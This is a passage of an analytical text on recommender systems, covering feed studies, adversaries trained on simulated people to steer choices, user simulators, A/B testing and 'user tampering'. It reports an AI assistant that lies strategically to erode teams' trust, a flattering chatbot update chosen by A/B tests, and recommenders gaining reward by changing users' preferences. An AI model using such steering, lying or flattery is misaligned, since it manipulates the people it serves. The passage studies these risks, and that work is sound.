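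Masood and colleagues found little sign that TikTok's feed responded immediately to likes. They collected 100 users' histories and used a video-analysis model to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters by content. They then compared each liked video with the 10, 50 and 100 videos before and after it. The earlier videos resembled the liked video more closely than the later ones did, the opposite of what they would expect if a like quickly brought more of the same. Shares followed the same pattern.

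Likes may still have an effect. People may tend to like a video at the end of a run of similar ones, when the feed has already adapted and is about to move on. Masood and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and also that the algorithm may explore more after a like. But the finding is evidence against the idea, which the bots' onsets might suggest, that one like visibly redirects a real person's feed.

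The same histories showed much more variety than the bots' feeds. On a typical day, a user received videos from about 52 clusters and spent half of their viewing time on five of them. But about four of those five were different the next day, and over six months a user's top five clusters accounted for only about a fifth of their viewing time. Part of this turnover is probably noise, because a user saw about 332 videos a day, or six per cluster, and one or two long videos could lift a cluster into the top five. Many clusters also group videos by format, such as people talking into microphones, so a persistent interest in betting could be spread across several of them.

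In a related test, 68 people browsed their own feeds and rated the videos. They gave slightly higher ratings to sessions that differed more from their past viewing. If that is generally true, a feed that narrowed as much as the simulated ones would begin to lose its users' interest, and an engagement-optimizing system would have a reason to keep mixing in other kinds of videos.

Researchers can also use donated data to compare topics. The Washington Post collected viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 US users, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025) republished the analysis. For each video on a topic, the Post counted how many of the user's previous 50 and next 50 videos were on the same topic. It averaged the differences separately for videos that users skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of. Canceling the effect of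 one full viewing took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

If these averages hold for everyone, a person who watches one in three cat videos and skips the rest will see fewer cat videos, while someone who does the same with mental health videos will see slightly more of them. The number stays constant if the person watches about 43% of cat videos, or 31% of mental health videos.

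TikTok called the method incomplete and said it doesn't reflect how the recommender works. Unlike the clones, the people in this analysis chose when to watch and when to skip. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may be having an anxious week and also searching for the subject, which would bring in more such videos. The analysis therefore shows that the topic lingers, but not how much of this is due to the recommender's response to a skip.

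Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggests that a topic may become sticky because people want it only some of the time. A system that predicts behaviour accurately would then give little weight to a few skips, since the person will probably watch again next week. It would treat someone who is trying to give up the topic the same way, because their skips look the same at first.

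The Post also tracked how long people used the app. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. This would be expected if the loop were making the feed more attractive, but the Post had no comparison group. If it identified light users by their viewing at the start, some of them would have been having an unusually quiet week, and their use would have risen anyway. The figures also don't show when use becomes a habit, a threshold that a US state alleges TikTok has calculated.

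Some of the people the Post interviewed fit the definition of vulnerability better than any bot could. Amy Russell watched videos about ADHD for two years, sought an assessment and received a diagnosis that she says changed her life for the better. She was glad the feed had shown her those videos but now wanted fewer of them. About one in eleven of the videos TikTok showed her still concerned mental health, and scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

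Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, said TikTok was "bombarding" her with videos about the symptoms that made her anxious. She pressed "Not Interested", but it no longer seemed to work. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict such accounts, because their bots rejected every video on a topic, while people are less consistent and may expect more than a statistically significant reduction. Stephen-Lane's case fits the description of a vulnerability, since on reflection she wanted the videos gone. But it's unclear whether TikTok gained from it, because she had to stop using the app for a time and it lost all her viewing while she was away.

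## Training on simulated people

In the TikTok experiments, researchers copied an account and tried a different behaviour on each copy. A recommender can't copy or reset Tom, and he reacts to only a few hundred videos a day. But its engineers can fit a model, called a user simulator, to records of how people behave and train the recommender on it. The simulator can produce millions of reactions in a short time, and engineers can restart it from any point.

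### From ordinary records to new people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), showed that a strategy learned on simulated people can steer real people's choices. In their main experiment, a participant chooses between two squares 100 times, and some choices earn a cent. Before each choice, a program called the adversary sets whether each square will pay. Its goal is to get the participant to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither offers more money overall.

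1. **Fit a model of people.** Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. After each choice, the network updates a short list of numbers, its internal state, and predicts the next choice.
2. **Train the adversary.** They froze the network and let the adversary play against it. Using reinforcement learning, the adversary earned a reward each time the simulated player chose the target.
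3. **Face new people.** In games with 157 new participants, the network made no choices. It followed each person's play, and the adversary used its internal state to decide where to place the next rewards.

The new participants chose the target 70% of the time. Simulated players had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

The second step would have been impractical with live people. To find the best adversary, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 settings at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated games for each comparison. Those games involved 32 million choices, which would take one person about a year at one per second without a break. By comparison, the 484 people had supplied about 48,000 choices.

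The adversary worked mainly through timing. It placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. Some simulated players tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing. The adversary used up a reward on the other square just as they went back.

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the method to two more tasks. In one, the go/no-go task, participants press a key when they see a common symbol and don't press it when they see a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols. It moved more of the rare ones towards the end, where people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

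In the trust game, the participant receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some to a partner. The experimenters triple that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. The partner was an adversary rewarded for its own earnings. It returned up to 75% of small early investments, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

| Task | People used to fit the model | New people | Adversary follows the individual? | Result with new people |
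|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Yes | 70% chose the target, on average |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | No | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 | Yes | Adversary earned more than a partner repaying at random |

They also trained an adversary in the trust game to equalize the two players' earnings. When it played with 155 new people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments. The same method can be used for whatever goal the reward specifies.

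In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in a less artificial setting. Teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant and decided each round how much to rely on one another and on the assistant. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the next 15, it decided when to give a wrong answer using a model that predicted how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the student who had been most accurate so far. Data from 25 teams were enough to build a model that predicted trust well, and the assistant's lies lowered the teams' scores.

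### General knowledge and individual tracking

The go/no-go adversary was open-loop, meaning it received no information about the participant's responses. It therefore caused the 2.2 extra errors by exploiting what tires or distracts people in general. The adversaries in the other two tasks were closed-loop, so each person's behaviour affected what the adversary did next.

Even the closed-loop adversaries weren't trained further during the live games. Their strategies and the network's parameters stayed fixed, and only the internal state differed from person to person. A recommender has the same division between its shared parameters, θ, and Tom's record, h. Because 484 other people had already supplied the training trials, the adversary could start steering each new participant from the first few choices.

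Dezfouli and colleagues didn't run both designs on the same task, so their results don't show how much the tracking added. A competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* allows a rough comparison. It used the same game, with 25 rewards on each option, and tested its entries on 3,521 people. Some entries fixed the rewards in advance, and others reacted to each participant.

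The winner was a reactive program written by hand, without a trained simulator. It rewarded choices of the target in a regular pattern and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other option (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the program's developers, their best fixed schedule reached about 64%, close to the best in its category. The fixed schedule, which was the same for everyone, therefore achieved about 14 of the 20 percentage points above an even split. Reacting to the individual may account for the other six, but this estimate is approximate because the two programs also used different tactics.

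The hand-written program did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, so exploiting people in this game doesn't require a simulator. The competition's organizers nevertheless conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models of choice were the most successful basis for steering people. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the hand-written program's win, unless it refers to the fixed schedules.

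Participants collected fewer rewards because of the steering, although they were trying to collect as many as possible. Under the winning program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6.

### When the model is wrong

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. They then swapped the two adversaries. All the results in this table come from simulated players.

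| Adversary trained against | Target choices by simulated humans | Target choices by simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Simulated Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Against simulated humans, the adversary trained on Q-learners scored 8.1 points above an even split, less than a third of the 26.4 points scored by the adversary trained on simulated humans. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on simulated humans achieved about a fifth of the other's advantage. People and Q-learners both learn from rewards, but a strategy that depends on the details of how one learns works poorly on the other. The adversary trained on simulated humans kept about three-quarters of its advantage over an even split when it faced live people, so the network was evidently a much better model of people than Q-learning is. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap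 may reflect differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test.

Another possible cause is extrapolation error, which arises when a system relies on a model's predictions about situations missing from the model's training data. Suppose a platform's logs contain runs of at most three betting clips, and men like Tom finish 70% of the clips. A simulator trained on these logs might predict the same rate for a run of 30, which would mean 21 finished clips. A system that plans with this simulator would choose the run of 30. If the real Tom closes the app after six clips, he will have finished only about four.

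Planning makes errors in the simulator more likely to matter, because the system searches for the strategy that earns the most simulated reward, even if that strategy works only because of an error. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks, with at most ten units, to limit the problem. They also propose testing the strategy on real people, refitting the model to the new data and repeating until the strategy works. They expect this to succeed in many cases, but each round requires more data from real people.

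### Simulated users for recommenders

Recommender engineers want simulators because logs don't record how users would respond to items they never saw, and live tests are expensive and may give users a worse experience (*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, 2026). Many recent simulators are language models instructed to act as a particular kind of user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) surveys this work, including an attempt to train a news recommender without any real interactions. *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping assistant on simulated customers but leaves tests with real ones to future work.

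In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked simulators against 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian e-commerce platform. The best simulator, a small language model they had trained on such sessions, correctly predicted both the kind of action and the item for 32% of shoppers' next actions within a session. Yet when it ran freely, it almost exactly reproduced the overall click rate, which is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

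They also simulated an A/B test that the platform had already run on two ranking policies. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates. Four other simulators built or trained to imitate users reproduced between 2% and 30%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the difference by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. All of them favoured the right policy, but most would have misled an engineer weighing the gain against drawbacks. The comparison covered only one pair of policies.

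Zhao and colleagues test personalization by comparing groups of users, such as frequent and infrequent buyers. A simulator can do well on this test by capturing what each group shares, without capturing anything particular to Tom.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person to predict that person's answers. Two early studies reported that twins predicted people's answers 85% and 88% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions.

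| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy measures how close the answers are on the scale, and even random answers score 0.629. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' averages also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so a twin study is about as precise as a survey of ten people.

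One of the early studies also reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated this across questions for each person. A simulated twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences nearly everyone shares, such as liking holidays more than dentists, even if it captures nothing specific to the person it simulates. Targeting an individual requires predicting whether that person responds more strongly than other people do.

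In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in 12 psychology experiments. In one, on how wording affects people's choices, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for their twins. But the twins could barely predict who would respond more than others in the same condition, with a correlation of 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Those twins ran on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. In an easier test, on political attitudes closely tied to party membership, GPT-5.4 reached 0.22. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that most models' predictions of personality stayed near the population average, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

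These results suggest that a detailed description of a person is a poor substitute for records of the behaviour in question. They don't show that a feed is equally bad at predicting individuals, because a feed has those records. It predicts whether Tom will finish a video from thousands of videos he has already finished or skipped, while the twins had to answer unfamiliar questions from questionnaire answers.

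### Simulated people who stay

Simulators can be wrong about the people who matter most. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and its customers, 793 of whom eventually paid. In a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message at several points, and a second model rated the real and simulated messages for interest in buying.

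The simulator matched eventual buyers closely but made non-buyers seem too interested. Resistance appeared in 13.5% of non-buyers' simulated messages, compared with 25.1% of their real ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Instructing the simulator that customers could lose interest greatly reduced the average error, but mostly by making eventual buyers seem less keen than they were.

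A sales agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works. The same error in a simulator of feed users would be more serious. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the risk that users will quit limits how far a platform can exploit them. A recommender trained on simulated users who rarely quit would learn to push past that limit. It would then harm some real users and lose their engagement.

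### When simulation can replace real interactions

Simulation works best for reactions that many people share, in situations the logs already cover. Both conditions held in the two-squares game, where the model was trained on data from other people playing the same game and the rewards followed the same overall limits. A large platform could meet both conditions for former gamblers if its logs include enough of them watching betting clips. It could then work out strategies for ordering the clips before Tom joined, and would need his first reactions only to choose among them.

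A simulator fitted to other people can't help a recommender learn a weakness that only Tom has. Simulators are also unreliable over long sequences, because each wrong prediction changes what the simulated user sees next and can lead to situations missing from the training data. This unreliability also limits what simulated political users can show about user tampering.

A platform therefore still needs live tests, though perhaps far fewer. The simulations alone didn't show that one simulator had reproduced 71% of the A/B effect while the other had more than doubled it. Zhao and colleagues knew this only because the platform had already tried both policies on real shoppers.

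## Population experiments and per-user adaptation compared

Large platforms also use A/B tests like the one in the shopping study to decide which changes to keep. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that services with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and it cites a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

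Population experiments give a platform a second way to discover what people find hard to resist, without knowing anything about a particular person. If engineers turn on autoplay for a million randomly chosen users and average viewing time rises, the company can turn it on for everybody. If most of those users would, on reflection, rather have stopped watching, autoplay exploits a weakness that most users share.

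Pooling people also makes slow outcomes quick to study. Collecting 1,360 weekly observations of whether Tom is still using the app would take 26 years. An experiment can collect that many in a week from 1,360 people, but the result describes those people on average.

Per-user adaptation is better at finding strong reactions to particular videos. For example, 32 videos are enough to detect Tom's response to betting clips. A design that affects only his daily total is much harder to evaluate on him alone. If that total has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, detecting a 30-minute increase takes 28 days with the design and 28 without it.

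| | A/B test | Per-user adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| What can vary | Anything engineers can build, such as autoplay | What the system may choose for one person, such as the next video |
| What it can find | Effects large enough to move an average | One person's strong responses |
| Data needed | Thousands to millions of people | Tens to thousands of reactions, fewer with data from similar users |
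| Usual time | Days to weeks | Minutes for strong reactions, months or years for weak or delayed ones |
| What it tends to miss | Effects on a small minority | Effects that appear late or seldom |

### How an average dilutes an effect

Suppose a new design adds D minutes to the daily viewing of a fraction f of users and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is then fD. Putting this into the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

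n = 15.7 × (σ/fD)² = (1/f²) × 15.7 × (σ/D)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily viewing across people. If only 2% of users respond to the design, the average effect is one fiftieth as large as it would be if everyone did, and detecting it takes 50², or 2,500, times as many people. The table is based on an assumed σ of 60 minutes and an assumed increase of 30 minutes for each user who responds.

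| Share who respond | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 minutes | 63 |
| 20% | 6 minutes | 1,570 |
| 2% | 36 seconds | 157,000 |
| 0.2% | 3.6 seconds | 15.7 million |
| 0.02% | 0.36 seconds | 1.57 billion |

A start-up with 100,000 users couldn't detect an exploit that works on 2% of them. But the short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied has more than 400 million daily users and could fill two groups of 157,000 with less than 0.1% of them. On the largest platforms, dilution therefore hides only responses much rarer than 2%.

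Some real tests are large enough. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a Pinterest study, describes a two-month experiment in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The new ranking model increased clicks on images that people had saved earlier by roughly 1 to 1.4%. Under the table's assumptions, a test of that size could detect an average change of four seconds a day, equivalent to a 30-minute daily change for one user in 440. But a company can't test every idea on 24 million people, because it has to divide its users among experiments.

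A comparison of two recommenders is also diluted because they often pick the same items. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) points out that observations of these shared choices add noise but reveal little about the difference between the recommenders. It proposes a way to choose which items to show during a test so that the observations are more informative. In simulations, this produced more accurate estimates than existing methods.

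### Harm that the average hides

Suppose autoplay makes 2% of users sleep half an hour less a night and doesn't affect anyone else's sleep. The average loss is 36 seconds. The platform records viewing time for everyone in the experiment, but it has to ask people how they slept. If 10,000 people in each group answer, and sleep has a standard deviation of an hour, the survey can detect an average loss of about 2.4 minutes or more. To reach that average, the affected 2% would have to lose almost two hours each. If they lost half an hour but the other 98% slept 37 seconds longer, the average effect would be about zero, and comparing averages wouldn't reveal the harm however many people answered.

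*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on another workshop with platform staff. It concludes that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. Because these results are averages, they could mean that most changes do little to anyone, or that some do a lot to a few people.

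Another problem with engagement averages is that they count exploited users' extra viewing as a benefit. If a design adds 30 minutes of viewing for 2% of users and cuts viewing by half a minute for each of the other 98%, average viewing rises by about seven seconds. A test with 4.7 million people per group would probably favour the design, although nearly everyone watched less.

### Estimating effects for different kinds of people

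Between a single average and a separate lesson about each person lies the estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects, which are effects that differ from one person to another. *Decoding ML Decision* (2026), a paper on large ranking systems, defines the effect on one user as that user's outcome with a change minus the same user's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both at once. Analysts therefore estimate the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, x:

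τ(x) = E[outcome with the change − outcome without it | x]

Analyzing susceptible users separately avoids much of the dilution if the platform can tell who is likely to respond. In the example with a 30-minute effect on 2% of users, 63 susceptible people in each group are enough. A random group of 3,150 contains about that many, so the test needs 50 times as many people as an undiluted one, not 2,500 times. Searching through 1,000 possible subgroups would require a stricter threshold, since about 50 of them would pass the usual one by chance. That roughly triples the number of people needed, to about 9,600 per group, still far below the 157,000 needed when all users are analyzed together.

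Instagram has used this method to decide who should receive a daily notification about new stories. According to Meta (2022), the previous system predicted how likely each person was to click. It sent many notifications to active users who would have opened the app and seen the stories anyway. Engineers then ran an experiment that dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%, and trained a neural network on the results to predict

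(chance that the user is active if the notification is sent) − (chance that the user is active if it is dropped)

Instagram sent the notification only when this difference was large enough. It sent substantially fewer notifications than before, with no decline in engagement.

Most users probably welcomed the change. But the predicted difference measures how susceptible each user is to notifications, and the system sends them to the people whose behaviour they alter most. Someone who is trying to stay off Instagram but gives in whenever the phone buzzes would rank well above someone who opens the app twenty times a day regardless.

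Estimates for subgroups are less reliable than overall averages. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) analyses a travel platform's experiment with a free benefit for people booking hotels, with 18.5 million observations in each group. It shows that a model's estimates for particular groups can be biased even when the experiment is randomized and the model includes group membership. Luo and colleagues divided users by how much celebrity content they had received before the bedtime campaign. The campaign seemed to increase that content most for users in the middle of the range, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, even in a sample of 200,000 people.

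*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) notes that teams with little experimental expertise often struggle to find the subgroups that a change helps or harms, and suggests using simulated users to screen for them. This works only if the simulation accurately reproduces differences between people, but the digital twins in Wang, Hunt and colleagues' experiments could barely predict which people would respond more than others.

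### What personalization adds to engagement

Zielnicki and colleagues modeled Netflix viewing to estimate how much engagement comes from adapting to individuals. In their model, replacing the current recommender with random suggestions would reduce engagement by 16%, while replacing it with a popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12%. The popularity ranking therefore recovers only about a quarter of the engagement lost under random suggestions, and the rest depends on adapting to the individual. They checked the model against an experiment that varied how prominently Netflix displayed different categories of titles. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the results.

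They also compared people who received a recommendation for a title with an average user who didn't. Recommending a title to an average user tripled the chance of watching it, but this effect accounted for only 6.8% of the difference in the chance of watching between the two. About 51% arose because the recipients were more likely to watch the title anyway, and about 42% because the recommendation had a larger effect on them than it would have had on the average user. Netflix's recommender thus reaches people who are unusually responsive to each suggestion. The estimates don't measure how many of those people were glad they watched.

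Spotify's results suggest how personalization differs from a feature that pushes everyone the same way. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment with personalized podcast recommendations designed solely to increase listening. The recommendations increased engagement and reduced the variety of podcasts that the average user streamed by 11.51%. Variety across all users rose by 5.96%, because people's listening became less alike.

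Experiments with chronological feeds overstate the effect of per-user adaptation alone, because they also remove ranking by quality and other general criteria. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test in which a mostly chronological feed had reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and it was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, on average over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

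Personalizing notifications has added much less. *TIM* (2024) describes a model that predicts when each user is likely to click. Compared with spreading notifications evenly over time, the model increased the click rate by 1%, daily users by 0.1% and watch time by 0.066%. Neither the number of notifications nor the share of users who switched them off changed significantly. Part of the gain may come from avoiding hours that suit hardly anyone, which a platform could learn without a model of each user. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that a new system for choosing which videos Kuaishou promotes in notifications raised the click rate by about 1% and daily users by 0.126%.

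The language-learning app Duolingo combines population experiments with per-user adaptation. It tests each new reminder on a small number of learners and adds the best ones to a pool. It used to pick reminders from the pool at random, but later built a bandit algorithm to choose them. The algorithm's reward is a completed lesson, and its developers started with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Many committed learners finish a lesson whatever message they receive, so the developers compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

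Duolingo found that the best reminder depended on the language a person was studying. Reminders also became less effective with repetition, so its algorithm avoids messages that a learner has seen recently. Duolingo says more people completed lessons within weeks, and that the algorithm brought back tens of thousands of new learners. Although the messages sound personal, most of what Duolingo describes is knowledge about groups. The main individual element is the record of which reminders each person has already received.

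### Experiments that choose the learning algorithm

A company can also use an A/B test to choose between two recommenders that adapt to individuals, and dilution then no longer keeps effects on small groups from being detected. Imagine 100 kinds of video, each of which adds five minutes a day for a different 1% of users. Promoting one kind to everybody would raise average viewing by three seconds a day, and detecting that would take about 23 million people per group. A recommender that found each person's weakness would raise the average by the full five minutes, which a test with 2,300 people per group could detect. The company could adopt this recommender without anyone learning that betting clips work on Tom. Instagram's automated search for ranking weights is one example of choosing algorithms by their results.

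Selection can also favour recommenders that change their users, even if each one optimises only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in simple simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour, as when a feed alters its users' tastes. The incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the change would improve the system's results but the learning algorithm doesn't account for this.

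In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chooses between "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next turn's reward by one point. A learner that never cooperates averages −0.5 points a turn, and one that always does averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so learners counted only the present reward. Such learners should never cooperate, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did.

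The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters the settings of all of them. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored better and the training copied them. This happened even when selection took place after every turn, because a learner that cooperated on one turn had probably cooperated on the turn before.

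The incentive didn't always stay hidden without selection. Q-learning, the simple algorithm that Dezfouli and colleagues also used, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero. Its present and previous actions were usually the same, so it credited the present action with the previous one's reward.

Krueger and colleagues' second setting was a simulated news site. On each turn a user arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic. Users visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The recommenders were trained only to predict clicks accurately. The researchers ran 20 trials with selection among 20 recommenders every ten turns, and 20 matching trials without it.

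Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred turns. At the same accuracy, selected recommenders caused more change than unselected ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

The researchers also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment would benefit another. This largely restored the intended behaviour in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site.

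Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interest and loyalty into the simulation, so the results can't show how strongly real feeds change people. Population-based training also selects more intensely than most product testing, since it copies trained models automatically and repeatedly. But each group of users in an ordinary A/B test normally stays with one recommender, so the group's later engagement includes the effects of what that recommender did to it earlier, and this is the feature that matters most. OpenAI released an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 after favourable A/B tests.

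### When the recommender learns from the experiment

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied shows how an experiment can alter the recommender as well as the users. The ranking bonus changed at most about one in 400 of a day's recommendations, and only about 16% of the treated group received a reminder because of it. Late-night use rose by an average of 14.75% across the whole treated group. If the bonus affected people only by showing them a reminder, late-night use rose by about 93% among those 16%. Their total use rose by 13.5%.

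Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treated group eight weeks later. Live-stream viewing, which a different part of the app handles, didn't change. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that people hadn't simply become more attached to the platform, although they can't fully rule that out.

The two groups also shared a recommender, so what it learned from treated users may have affected everyone else's feed. That would make the difference between the groups smaller than the true effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping the groups' data apart can cause a different error, because the algorithm may then behave differently in the test than after launch.

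### Longer tests and less aggressive designs

Companies that select for engagement don't always end up with the most aggressive design. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test in which some users received only the notifications the company judged relevant. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

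Facebook also ran the opposite experiment, removing several quality measures from some users' ranking formula. The largest effects came from no longer penalizing clickbait and pages made mainly to carry advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that wants to keep users for years has a reason to avoid some designs that perform better in a two-week test.

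Such reversals seem uncommon. In 200 Netflix experiments, results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. Pinterest tested badges for more than a year, and their effect on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but remained positive. Workshop participants agreed that most short-term effects keep their direction, with changes to content quality among the main exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce and that the experiments companies keep running for a long time are not typical.

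Tests also have to run long enough for the effect of a change to build up. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to produce half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it.

The reversals at Facebook and YouTube involved things that annoy many people, such as clickbait and irrelevant notifications. Long tests are less likely to catch exploits that work on only a minority of users. Suppose that betting clips add 30 minutes a day for 2% of users but cause one in ten of those users to quit within a year. If 80% of all users would otherwise have stayed, the clips reduce that share to 79.8%, and a test would need about 630,000 people per group for a year to detect the difference.

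Even a company that detected the loss might keep the clips. The platform loses 1.8 hours (108 minutes) of daily viewing for each person who quits, but the nine who remain watch a combined 270 minutes more. The year-long test would favour the clips unless they also discouraged other users or the company measured something besides viewing time.

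## User tampering: gaining engagement by changing the user

Betting clips hold Tom's attention because he used to gamble. A recommender could also gain engagement by changing people, for example by giving someone a new interest in betting. User tampering is a learned policy of changing a user's preferences because the changed user yields more reward. It can occur only if recommendations affect what the person wants and the new preferences later bring the system more reward than the old ones would have.

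Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote about it in 2019. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training a recommender over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

### When changing someone pays

Suppose Mia finishes 50% of the cooking videos she sees and 30% of the dieting videos. A week of dieting videos would make her worry about her weight, and the week after she would finish 80% of them. With a discount factor of γ per week, the expected reward from one video in each week is

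cooking both weeks: 0.5 + 0.5γ

dieting both weeks: 0.3 + 0.8γ

Dieting loses 0.2 in the first week and gains 0.3 in the second, so it pays if γ is above 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

Smaller changes can pay if they last. If tampering costs c now and gains g in each of the next n weeks, it pays when

g(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) > c

Suppose the dieting videos would raise Mia's completion rate only to 55%. The gain of 0.05 can't make up for the loss of 0.2 within two weeks, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it can if the change lasts six weeks.

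The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the change to happen and then increase engagement. With a discount factor of 0.9 per track, as in Matveev and colleagues' music recommender, a like 100 tracks from now has almost no value. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a short horizon should in theory prevent a system from learning to influence users, because it couldn't detect slow changes in their preferences. This protection is incomplete because moods can change within minutes, and experiments that compare recommenders can select for influence that no single recommender planned.

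### The causal diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, to analyse user tampering. At each step, the diagram includes a recommendation, the system's record of the user, a reward, and the user's actual interests, which the system can't observe.

On the intended path through the diagram, the user clicks or skips a recommendation, and that response enters the record and determines the reward. The system gets more reward on this path by recommending what the user already likes. On the other path, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which changes how the user responds to a later recommendation, and that later response brings the reward.

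*Agent Incentives* (2021), the source of the method, calls the second kind of path an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the user's interests is a means of obtaining reward. The arrows show only that the system can possibly influence those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can also increase its expected reward by doing so.

A system may never learn to tamper, even if tampering is learnable. They therefore compare its policy with the one the same training would produce in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. They say the real policy "exploits" tampering only if the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation.

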